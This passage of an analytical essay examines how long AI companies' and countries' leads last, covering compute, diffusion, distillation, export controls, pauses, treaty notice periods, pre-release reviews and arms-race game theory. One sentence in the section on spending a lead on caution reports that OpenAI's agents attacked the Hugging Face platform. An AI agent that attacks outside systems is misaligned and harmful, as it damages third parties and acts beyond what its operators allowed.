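He still thinks that a shorter lead is enough when progress is faster, and that a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start could probably gain a decisive advantage. Paul Christiano agreed that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but not that a company could. After the correction, the disagreement is mainly about how concentrated AI research will be.

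### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Davidson's argument is about countries and doesn't require the leader to attack anyone. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the larger one keeps the same share of the total. But if AI can do all kinds of work, an economy can use its output to build more AI systems and robots, which produce more output. Davidson expects growth to accelerate as a result, though he notes most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much.

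He illustrates this with an equation in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

Y₀ is the starting size and k is a constant. For example, two economies might start at 60 and 40 units, initially growing at 6 and 4 percent a year.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
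| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The equation reaches infinity in year 17, so it can describe growth only until something slows it down. But the larger economy becomes overwhelmingly dominant before then.

Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow together as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it stopped trading with other countries, they could outgrow it. A country or alliance therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks the United States and its allies together already have that share, and that the United States might reach it alone through its lead in AI.

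No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers around the world. Ending trade suddenly might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. Davidson doesn't think this would necessarily stop a leader, because an economy that doubles every year or faster would soon recover. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

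Davidson finds the spread of technology to other countries the most convincing objection. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. A country with advanced AI would also earn the most by combining it with workers and factories abroad. For example, American AI systems might teach German workers to build robots in German factories, so the new technology would be in Germany from the start. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

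### Would copying speed up too?

In a discussion of Davidson's post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo disagreed that stopping diffusion would take a special effort. He argued that even if the leader's research became 100 times faster, people would still leak, spy and reverse-engineer at human speed, so a product would be obsolete by the time they had copied it. Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention, since someone who copies starts with more clues.

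In Gan's formula, the effect of faster research on the lead depends heavily on whether δ also rises. Suppose both sides' own research becomes 100 times faster, but δ stays the same. The time lead is still six months, but the leader now makes as much progress in those six months as it used to make in 50 years. If δ also becomes 100 times larger, the time lead falls to less than two days.

The two writers found that Davidson had been assuming both sides would have similarly capable AI, while Kokotajlo had been assuming only the leader would. Kokotajlo accepted that copying might speed up almost as much as invention if other countries had equally good AI. Davidson accepted that a country whose AI was six months behind might be too slow to copy the leader's products. He thought it could still catch up if AI progress then slowed while factories and robots took many more years to build. Kokotajlo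 expected the industrial growth to come too soon for that.

They also disagreed about how much power a leader's suppliers would have over it. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that TSMC in Taiwan uses to produce the most advanced chips. Davidson argued that such companies could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the runner-up instead. Kokotajlo thought a leader with superhuman AI could get around them by buying ASML, hiring its staff or stealing its data.

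Compute was the one advantage Kokotajlo thought could quickly cancel a six-month lead. He imagined Israel six months ahead with 5 percent of the world's compute, while the United States had more than ten times as much. He dropped the example because he thought the United States would catch up "pretty fast".

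## How long leads in AI have lasted

The record of AI companies since 2023 is a partial test of Kokotajlo's guess about compute, because several companies have been ahead and others have spent heavily to catch up.

### Who has been first

The research group Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 new leaders up to June 2026. Their median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the longest, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

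Companies hold first place for longer than models do, because a leading model is often overtaken by a newer one from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 passed it, and together the two kept OpenAI in front for 194 days. In 2025, OpenAI led with o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro from 10 June until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error.

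The leader changed in late 2026. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were tied for first at 169, three points ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The leader also depends on the field. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that Astra was ahead in mathematics, while an earlier Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, was still better at software engineering.

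Anthropic is the clearest case of a later entrant overturning a lead. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, so it started with much of OpenAI's expertise. It doesn't seem to have needed to spend more than OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares both companies' 2025 spending on compute with that of two Chinese competitors, and the comparison implies that OpenAI spent more than Anthropic.

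### How far behind the followers are

Every model to top the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI estimates that the best Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best of these open-weight models trailed the leading model by an average of four months. It measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average was six months if the open-weight model had to have the higher score.

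The average difference in score was 8 points. The top score rose from 150 to 161 between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 16 points a year. At that rate, 8 points is six months of progress, which fits the stricter figure better.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models released in 2026, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. In longer simulated attacks on whole networks, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

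| Models that trail | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, general ability | since 2023 | 7 on average |
| Open-weight, general ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Open-weight, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Open-weight, cyberattacks (AISI) | most of 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| Open-weight, cyberattacks (AISI) | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Open-weight, cyberattacks (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

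The lag in general ability grew slightly while AISI's figure for cyberattacks fell, so there is no common trend. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results, and says they can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. By October, open-weight models had nearly caught up with those two on Epoch AI's cyber index, where Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored 160, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. The leading models had reached 171 by then.

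Confusing different abilities can make a lead seem to vanish. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled leading American ones on key benchmarks. Axios takes this as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink, but Amodei was referring only to cyber capabilities. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

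A lag that persists for years resembles the resting gap in Gan's formula, where a rival copies enough to keep pace with the leader but not enough to pass it. A simpler possible explanation comes from Anson Ho, who wrote *Keeping up with the GPTs* and suspects that the lag has changed little because the difference in compute has changed little.

### xAI and Meta

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, eight years after he helped found OpenAI. xAI says it built its first large data centre, in Memphis, in 122 days in 2024 and filled it with 100,000 Nvidia chips. That is almost exactly the four-month build time in the 1,000-unit example.

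Meta had worked on AI for years, but its open-weight Llama models trailed the leading models. It then raised its capital spending from about $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025 and recruited researchers from its competitors. It released the first model in its new Muse series in April 2026. The table compares both companies' models with earlier ones that scored about the same on Epoch AI's index.

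| Model | Released | Score | Earlier model with an equal or higher score | Months between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 139 | o1 (143), December 2024 | 2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 147 | o3 (147), April 2025 | 3 |
| Grok 4.3 Beta (xAI) | April 2026 | 149 | GPT-5 (150), August 2025 | 8 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | April 2026 | 155 | GPT-5.2 Pro (155), December 2025 | 4 |

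xAI's spending brought it close to parity in about two years, but not into the lead, and the parity didn't last. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored three points higher. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used seven to eight times as much training compute as GPT-5, though it labels these estimates speculative. Ho thinks both Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size. xAI had bought compute faster than it had gained expertise.

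That comparison may exaggerate xAI's advantage in compute, because it covers only the training of the finished model. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and OpenAI may well have had more total compute than xAI.

Heavy spending also brought Meta close to the lead. Muse Spark was about three points behind the best model when it came out, but GPT-5.5 Pro widened the gap to almost seven points two weeks later. Meta's total capital spending overstates what it paid to catch up in AI, because some of it supports advertising and social networks.

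*Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in October 2026, lists the results of a public vote in which users compare models without knowing their names. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ranked ninth overall, and none of xAI's Grok models made the top ten. No OpenAI model did either, although GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index that month, so the vote is weak evidence of how far xAI is behind.

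Neither company's late start left it far behind in compute. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that growth rate, at least 60 percent of all the capacity ever added arrived in the past year. A company that bought nothing until a year ago, and then bought as much as the leader, would have about 60 percent of the leader's total. After a second year of equal purchases, it would have 84 percent.

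### What a rival is allowed to buy

A Chinese company can't catch up this way, however much money it has. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues recount in *Beyond DeepSeek* that in October 2022 the US government restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 percent to China.

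Chinese companies can get around the controls by smuggling chips or by renting machines abroad through cloud services. But the largest models run best on systems that connect dozens of chips closely enough to work as one, and a company with enough chips in total may still lack such systems.

*Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (Kahl and Mitre) credits the American lead partly to these controls. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) emphasises that Chinese companies have narrowed the gap despite a shortage of compute. We can't tell from the lags how much the controls contributed, because Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the controls began. The controls may have had only a modest effect if Chinese companies, like the rival in Gan's simulation, get most of their progress from the leaders.

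Ho expects the controls to keep the gap from narrowing much for two or three years. After that, he thinks the gap will depend on how well China can make its own chips. The chief executive of Zhipu AI, the company behind the GLM models, has said the gap may be widening. RAND warns that controls aimed at the most advanced models may not be enough, because China could also gain an advantage by using AI on a larger scale.

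### What DeepSeek did with less

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that matched OpenAI's o1 on some tests. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Ho accepts the tenfold difference in training compute as a rough estimate but thinks many claims about R1's low cost are overstated.

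DeepSeek's R1 showed that a rival with a tenth of the training compute could come close to a leader within weeks. But DeepSeek was using an approach that OpenAI had already found, so R1 did not show that efficiency can replace compute. Ho argues that efficiency gains offset a shortage of compute only if they help the rival more than the leader. If both adopt the same improvement, a leader with ten times the compute keeps that advantage.

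New ideas don't clearly favour the rival. A shortage of compute may push it to try risky, unusual methods, but the leader can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Some improvements also save more compute on larger models. Each side can copy the other, especially since DeepSeek publishes its weights. Copying also takes time, and even a rival that understood a new model on the day it came out would need perhaps three months to train its own.

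Ho thinks the rival gains most from distillation, in which a company trains its model on the output of a better one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) from Claude, and about 4 billion are enough to distill R1 into a smaller model.

Distillation transfers some abilities better than others. The smallest model distilled from R1 scored 84 percent on a set of mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97, but only 34 percent on difficult science questions, compared with R1's 72. Ho tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It also can't put the rival ahead, because it passes on only what the leader's model can already do.

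DeepSeek's later results fit that conclusion. V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scored about the same as GPT-5 with roughly a seventh of the estimated training compute, but more than eight months later. The day before V4 Pro's release, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored almost 12 points higher. R1 also wasn't very useful, despite its test results. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used it for economically valuable work, whereas GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

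### How fast the compute requirement falls

A rival gains more by waiting when the compute needed for a given capability falls faster. Sytsma's model for RAND started from an estimate that this compute halves every six months. We can also make rough estimates from Epoch AI's data by pairing an older model with a newer one that scored about as well or better with less training compute.

| Older model | Newer model | Reduction in training compute | Months between them | Implied halving time in months |
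|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (126) | DeepSeek-V3 (133) | 6.4-fold | 21 | 8 |
| GPT-5 (150) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (150) | 6.8-fold | 8.5 | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142) | Qwen3-235B (145) | 6.9-fold | 5 | 1.8 |
| Grok 3 (139) | Kimi K2 (140) | 117-fold | 5 | 0.7 |

These estimates differ more than tenfold, mostly because they compare different models. Grok 3 used an unusually large amount of compute for its score, so almost any later model looks efficient next to it. The figure for GPT-5 is speculative. A newer model may also have been trained on an older one's output or use more compute to answer questions, and its training compute total includes neither.

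A rival with a tenth of the leader's training compute can reach the leader's present level once the compute needed for that level has halved 3.3 times. That takes about 27 months at the slowest rate in the table, 20 at Sytsma's rate and ten at the rate for GPT-5. Open-weight models have trailed by only four to seven months. If their developers used a tenth of the leaders' compute, the compute needed would have to halve every one to two months. Efficiency is unlikely to have improved that fast without help from the leaders' models. The followers may also have used more than a tenth of the leaders' compute.

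### When AI does the research

Followers could fall further behind if the leaders' models start to speed up the leaders' own research. As of April 2026, Ho considered this effect noticeable at most, but expected it to grow within a few years.

Fable 5.2 could be an early sign. It raised the record by five points about two months after GPT-6 Astra came out. The earlier pace of 16 points a year would have added about three in that time. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is one data point. The margins of error are much larger than the extra two points. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, ran from 158 to 170.

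Progress has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the top score began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models. Followers could adopt that method too, as DeepSeek did with R1. But when scores rise almost twice as fast, a rival that stays seven months behind trails by almost twice as many points.

Epoch AI tested more directly whether AI can do research work by giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, with the kind of information a new employee would get and no human help. Mantell and Stewart report that none of the models reliably met Epoch's standards. The best closed models did well at coding and data analysis but fell short at designing experiments and interpreting results. Open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, so a rival that had to rely on them would get less help with its research than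 a leader would.

The share of research that AI does is a poor measure of how much AI speeds it up. By Amdahl's law, a laboratory whose AI instantly did half of the work would only double its pace.

### Leads that the public cannot see

All these lags are measured between models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI notes that leading companies don't always release their best models, for reasons of safety, business or competition. It also thinks open-weight models do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers optimise more for the public tests. For both reasons, the real gap may be larger than the measured one.

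OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025. In between, o1 lost first place on Epoch AI's index to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although OpenAI already had a version of o3, which would win it back. In autumn 2026, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners two weeks before the public could use it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI was offering its most capable security model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to approved customers.

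Holding a model back also keeps rivals from training on its output. A leader that held models back more often could increase its real lead while reducing its measured lead.

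## What a notice or consultation period changes

So far, AI companies have mostly decided for themselves when to hold a model back. A law or treaty could instead impose a consultation period, a fixed wait between announcing a step and taking it, during which others can object or prepare. A two-month wait can protect the leader or let the rival win, depending on who has to wait, what has to stop and what each side must reveal.

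### Who waits and what stops

In the race to 1,000 units of progress, suppose the rival orders 150 units of compute on the first day, bringing its total compute to 200 in month 4. By then it has made 200 units of progress. It makes the other 800 at 200 a month and finishes in month 8, a month after the leader. The table shows what happens if a two-month wait begins on the day of the order.

| During the first two months | Leader finishes in month | Rival finishes in month | Winner |
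|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody waits | 7 | 8 | Leader |
| Only the leader waits | 9 | 8 | Rival |
| Both stop research, but the rival's new compute is still on its way | 9 | 8.5 | Rival |
| Both stop research, and building stops too | 9 | 10 | Leader |

In the third case, the pause sets the leader back more than the rival, even though both stop the same activity for the same time. The leader loses two months of progress at full speed. The rival loses two months at its old pace of 50 units a month, and its new machines make up those 100 units in half a month. A pause of this kind changes the winner if it lasts longer than about 40 days.

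The rival gains only from the part of the pause that overlaps with its build time. If both sides stop research in months 4 and 5, after the machines have arrived, the leader still wins by a month. If the pause starts in month 3, half of it overlaps, and the leader wins by only a week.

If building stops along with research, both sides are delayed by two months and the leader keeps its advantage. A leader should therefore prefer a complete freeze, and a rival with machines on order should prefer one that covers only research.

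### What each side learns

A consultation period can also require disclosure. In the third case, the rival wins only if the leader doesn't respond to the rival's order. If the rival must declare the order on the first day, the leader can immediately order 50 more units and finish in month 6.5, two months before the rival. If the leader learns of the order when the pause ends in month 2, it still finishes first, in month 7.5. The rival has to keep its order secret for four months to avoid losing.

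Disclosure can hurt the leader too, if the leader has to explain its methods. In the fourth case, where everything stops, the leader wins by a month, but the rival would win if what it learned during the consultation raised its expertise by more than 25%.

### How long there is to answer cheating

Gan's pause, in which research stops but compute keeps growing, resembles the third case. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader needs time to notice and restart its own research. For the leader to stay ahead,

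detection delay + restart delay < catch-up time

unless the pause is due to end before the follower could catch up anyway. The growth of compute cuts the follower's catch-up time from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after a year and 5.74 after two.

An inspection system can therefore become too slow during a pause even if it still detects cheating as quickly as it did at the start. Suppose inspectors need ten months to discover a secret programme and the leader can restart immediately once they do. That is soon enough if the follower starts cheating on the first day of the pause. If it starts a year later, it passes the leader more than a month before the inspectors notice.

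### Why cooperation ends in month 18.9

Even if a country can respond in time, it may not want the agreement. Gan adds a game in which both countries decide whether to comply and whether monitoring is worth its cost. Each country's payoffs, before subtracting the cost of monitoring, are as follows.

| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other side doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
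| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other side advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race. With monitoring, a country that cheats gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time and 1.0 if it is, because it then ends up in a race. If the chance of being caught in time is p, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average. This falls to 2.5, the value of complying, when p is about 32 percent. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating without catching most cheats, although at that detection rate a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

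When inspectors have less time, they must monitor more intensively to reach that 32 percent chance of detection. Inspectors who have six months to find a secret programme must work twice as intensively as those who have 12. Gan assumes that monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 times the monthly rate at which it would uncover a secret programme. Neither country will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, the difference between its payoffs from a mutual pause and a race.

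| Month of the pause | Catch-up time in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of cooperating after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay them.

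The date depends on inputs that Gan mostly assumed. He writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to national survival and strategic control, which he uses to calculate the payoffs. He also chose the monitoring cost and the 12 months the follower has to respond if the leader cheats. Changing one assumption at a time changes the date considerably.

| Assumption changed | Last month in which cooperation holds |
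|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower's time to answer the leader's cheating shrinks too | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | never holds |
| Both countries must do the same safety research | 25.5 |

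The threat to restart must also be believable. In the scenario behind Gan's figures, a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, twice the 40 percent he uses in the game. At 80 percent, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so the follower could cheat without fearing a restart. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and cooperation becomes possible in month 6.1, but only until month 10.4.

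Month 18.9 is therefore of little use as a forecast. The shrinking window is a firmer result, because it follows from letting compute grow while research is paused. If the agreement also froze the stock of compute, the catch-up time would stay the same throughout the pause.

### Notice periods in treaties

Arms control treaties often require a member to give notice before it leaves. Notice cuts the other side's detection delay to zero, but only if the departing state gives it, which a state planning a secret breakout would not do.

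The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. Either side could withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. Two days later, crews broke ground for interceptor silos at Fort Greely in Alaska. Engineers installed the first interceptor there in July 2004. Russia therefore had more than two and a half years to prepare, with six months coming from the notice period and the rest from the time needed for construction.

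The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons, requires a member to give three months' notice of withdrawal to the other members and the United Nations Security Council. North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. The treaty does not oblige a departing member to give up the reactors or materials it acquired as a member, so a country can build much of what it needs for a weapon before it gives notice.

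A draft treaty meant to close this gap appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. *Article XV* requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, to help inspectors certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI. The state must hand over its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips, or make them permanently inoperable. Even after it leaves, the other members can take "Protective Actions" against it if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

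Notice under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty gave the other side time to prepare for what the departing state would build. Under this agreement, a departing state has to give up the chips it would build with before it leaves. It would have little reason to do so unless it feared the Protective Actions more than it wanted to keep its chips. The 12-month period therefore matters less than whether the other members could enforce the terms.

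### Reviews before release

A review before release delays a finished model while the company continues its research and building. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that CAISI test the most capable American models before the public can use them. Khan (2026) examines the proposal line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Under the proposal, CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

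Khan objects that such a review would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. OpenAI's version would still require the company to publish the findings and its response, so a bad result could damage its reputation. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stricter system in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

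Under Article IV of the draft superintelligence treaty, countries would have to report training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for review before they begin. Larger runs would be illegal, including one the size of DeepSeek's R1. If the treaty's agency doesn't answer within 30 days, the run can go ahead, as under OpenAI's deadline. But the agency can extend the period as often as it likes, subject to appeal. Because of these extensions, an overloaded reviewer would delay the developer, whereas under OpenAI's rule it would let the model through.

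A review's effect on a lead also depends on when it happens. A wait before training slows the leader's progress, while a wait before release mainly leaves the rival less to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that if American companies hold each model for another six months, Chinese companies go six months longer without a new one to learn from.

Gan's formula for the resting gap can be extended to show how large this effect might be. If the rival can copy only what the leader had h months ago, the gap settles at

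(v − a) / δ + v·h

where v is the leader's speed, a the rival's own research and δ the rate of diffusion. In the earlier example, a six-month hold on releases eventually doubles the leader's gap from 600 units to 1,200, or 12 months, while the gap between released models stays at 600. If only half of the diffusion comes through released models and the rest through spies, hiring and publications, the lead settles at nine months.

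The leader loses sales while its best model sits unused during the notice or consultation period, which could leave it less money for research. A rule that made it publish detailed test results during that period would also give the rival back some of the benefit the leader gets from the wait.

### When talk is enough

A consultation period may also change the outcome just by letting the two sides talk. Economists call communication "cheap talk" if it takes no resources and binds nobody. Rivals may have reason to doubt cheap talk, since a competitor that plans to race can promise restraint as easily as one that doesn't.

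Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, found conditions under which it does help. In their model, two countries decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Almost every country prefers that neither arms, but would arm if it expected the other to. A few hawks prefer to arm whatever the other side does. Neither country knows for certain which kind the other is.

An invented example shows how a few hawks can cause an arms race. A country that stays unarmed while the other arms loses 100. A country that arms alone gains 5, minus the cost of its weapons. If both arm, each loses only the cost of its weapons. That cost is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 90, and each country knows only its own.

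Countries with costs below 5 are hawks, about 6 percent of the total. The risk of meeting one leads every country with a cost below about 10 to arm as well, so the share that arms rises to 11 percent. At 11 percent, countries with costs of up to 16 also arm, which raises the share to 18 percent. This continues until every country arms, although 94 percent would have preferred to hold back if they could have been sure the other side would too.

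Baliga and Sjöström show that when hawks are rare enough, the two sides can talk first and reach an equilibrium in which the chance of an arms race is close to zero. The talk has to separate countries with fairly low costs, which arm out of fear and so frighten others, from the majority with high costs. Promises of peace aren't enough, because a hawk would make the same promise. In the example, a country with a cost of 10 will arm if it sees more than about a 5 percent chance that the other side will, but one with a cost of 50 can tolerate a 47 percent chance. Once the low-cost countries have been separated out, the rest can trust each other even if a few hawks are hiding among them.

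Talk doesn't guarantee this result, since both sides can ignore what they hear and arm. It works only if most competitors prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. In Gan's game, before monitoring, each country gets 3.2 from racing alone and 2.5 from mutual restraint, so both are hawks and neither has any reason to believe the other's promises. With the revised payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum propose, racing alone is no better than mutual restraint, and reassurance could be enough. Whether a consultation needs inspectors therefore depends on how much each side thinks it would gain by winning alone.

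### Talks as a way to gain time

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, nothing happens while the countries talk. In a real race, a rival could propose talks because its machines are still on order. In the third case in the first table, the leader loses the race because of two months of such talks. The leader can protect itself by insisting that building stop too, or by agreeing only to talks shorter than 40 days, but either way it needs to know what the rival has ordered.

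The rival might also use the talks to learn the leader's methods, especially if the agreement needs inspections. Under Article IV, a country must hand over all the training code for the runs it reports and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The agency has to keep this secret unless it finds a violation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a similar proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists leaks of sensitive information among its drawbacks.

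Coe and Vaynman (2020), whom Gan cites, think arms control is rare because the openness that would prove a country's compliance can also threaten its security. Gan's monitoring cost covers only the resources that inspections use. If inspections also sped up diffusion, the follower would catch up sooner and cooperation would end before month 18.9.

Inspectors who report to neither competitor reduce this risk if they check for violations without passing on the methods they see. But a government has to trust them to keep its secrets from the other side and to find what the other side is hiding.

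### Spending a lead on caution

A leader could also slow down without waiting for an agreement and use some of its lead to make its technology safer. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, several heads of AI companies said they favoured slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

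Amodei wants to limit the speed of progress without halting training. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with an employee's access, that companies in democratic countries agree on those limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

Amodei also accepts that the American lead over China limits how far American companies can slow down by themselves (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). That limit is hard to reconcile with gaining a year or two. Epoch AI puts the average lead at seven months, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into a complete American pause. Part of Amodei's answer is to lengthen the lead through tighter controls on chips and better protection against theft.

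Slowing down uses up a lead more gradually than stopping. If the leader in Gan's formula halves its speed, the next 12 months of progress take 24 months, which gains a year. Whether it keeps its lead depends on where the rival's progress comes from.

| Rival's own research (units a month) | Rival's diffusion at the start (units a month) | What happens if the leader slows from 100 to 50 units a month |
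|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | The lead settles at 4.5 months |
| 80 | 20 | The rival passes the leader after about 15 months |

ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American companies so closely. If that seven-month difference had built up over the three years since 2023, China would have made most of its progress through its own research, which is closer to the second row than to Gan's figure of 81 percent from diffusion. ChinaTalk still expects limits on American companies' compute or methods to erase only part of their lead, partly because Chinese companies are short of chips.

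*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) relies on compute instead. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China, and that leading American companies have about 3.5 times as much as their Chinese counterparts. He estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which is consistent with Gan's assumption that research speed grows with the square root of compute. An American company could then match its Chinese counterpart's pace with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Parrack adds that companies may lose little by keeping a steadier pace, because accidents had already forced OpenAI to pause training and cancel a release.

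The advantage would be smaller if China pooled its compute in one project. If four American companies equally shared nine times China's compute, each would have 2.25 times as much as the Chinese project. By the same square-root relationship, each company's research would be only 1.5 times as fast.

The benefit of the extra time depends on what the rival does afterwards. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. It falls to 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months to do safety research, and to 27 percent if both pause for that long. But these figures assume that the first country to finish removes the danger from the other's AI. If the follower carries on regardless, a pause by the leader alone lowers the chance only from 99 to 94 percent.

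The timing of the slowdown matters too. A limit on monthly risk slows the leader mostly near the end, when its AI is most capable. In Gan's simulation, this raises the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, because the follower catches up just as both systems become most dangerous. If the leader instead devotes only 5 percent of its compute to capability research and 25 percent to safety throughout, the chance falls to 41 percent. Both results again assume that the first arrival ends the danger. They suggest that a leader should slow down early and steadily, before the rival is close to dangerous capabilities.

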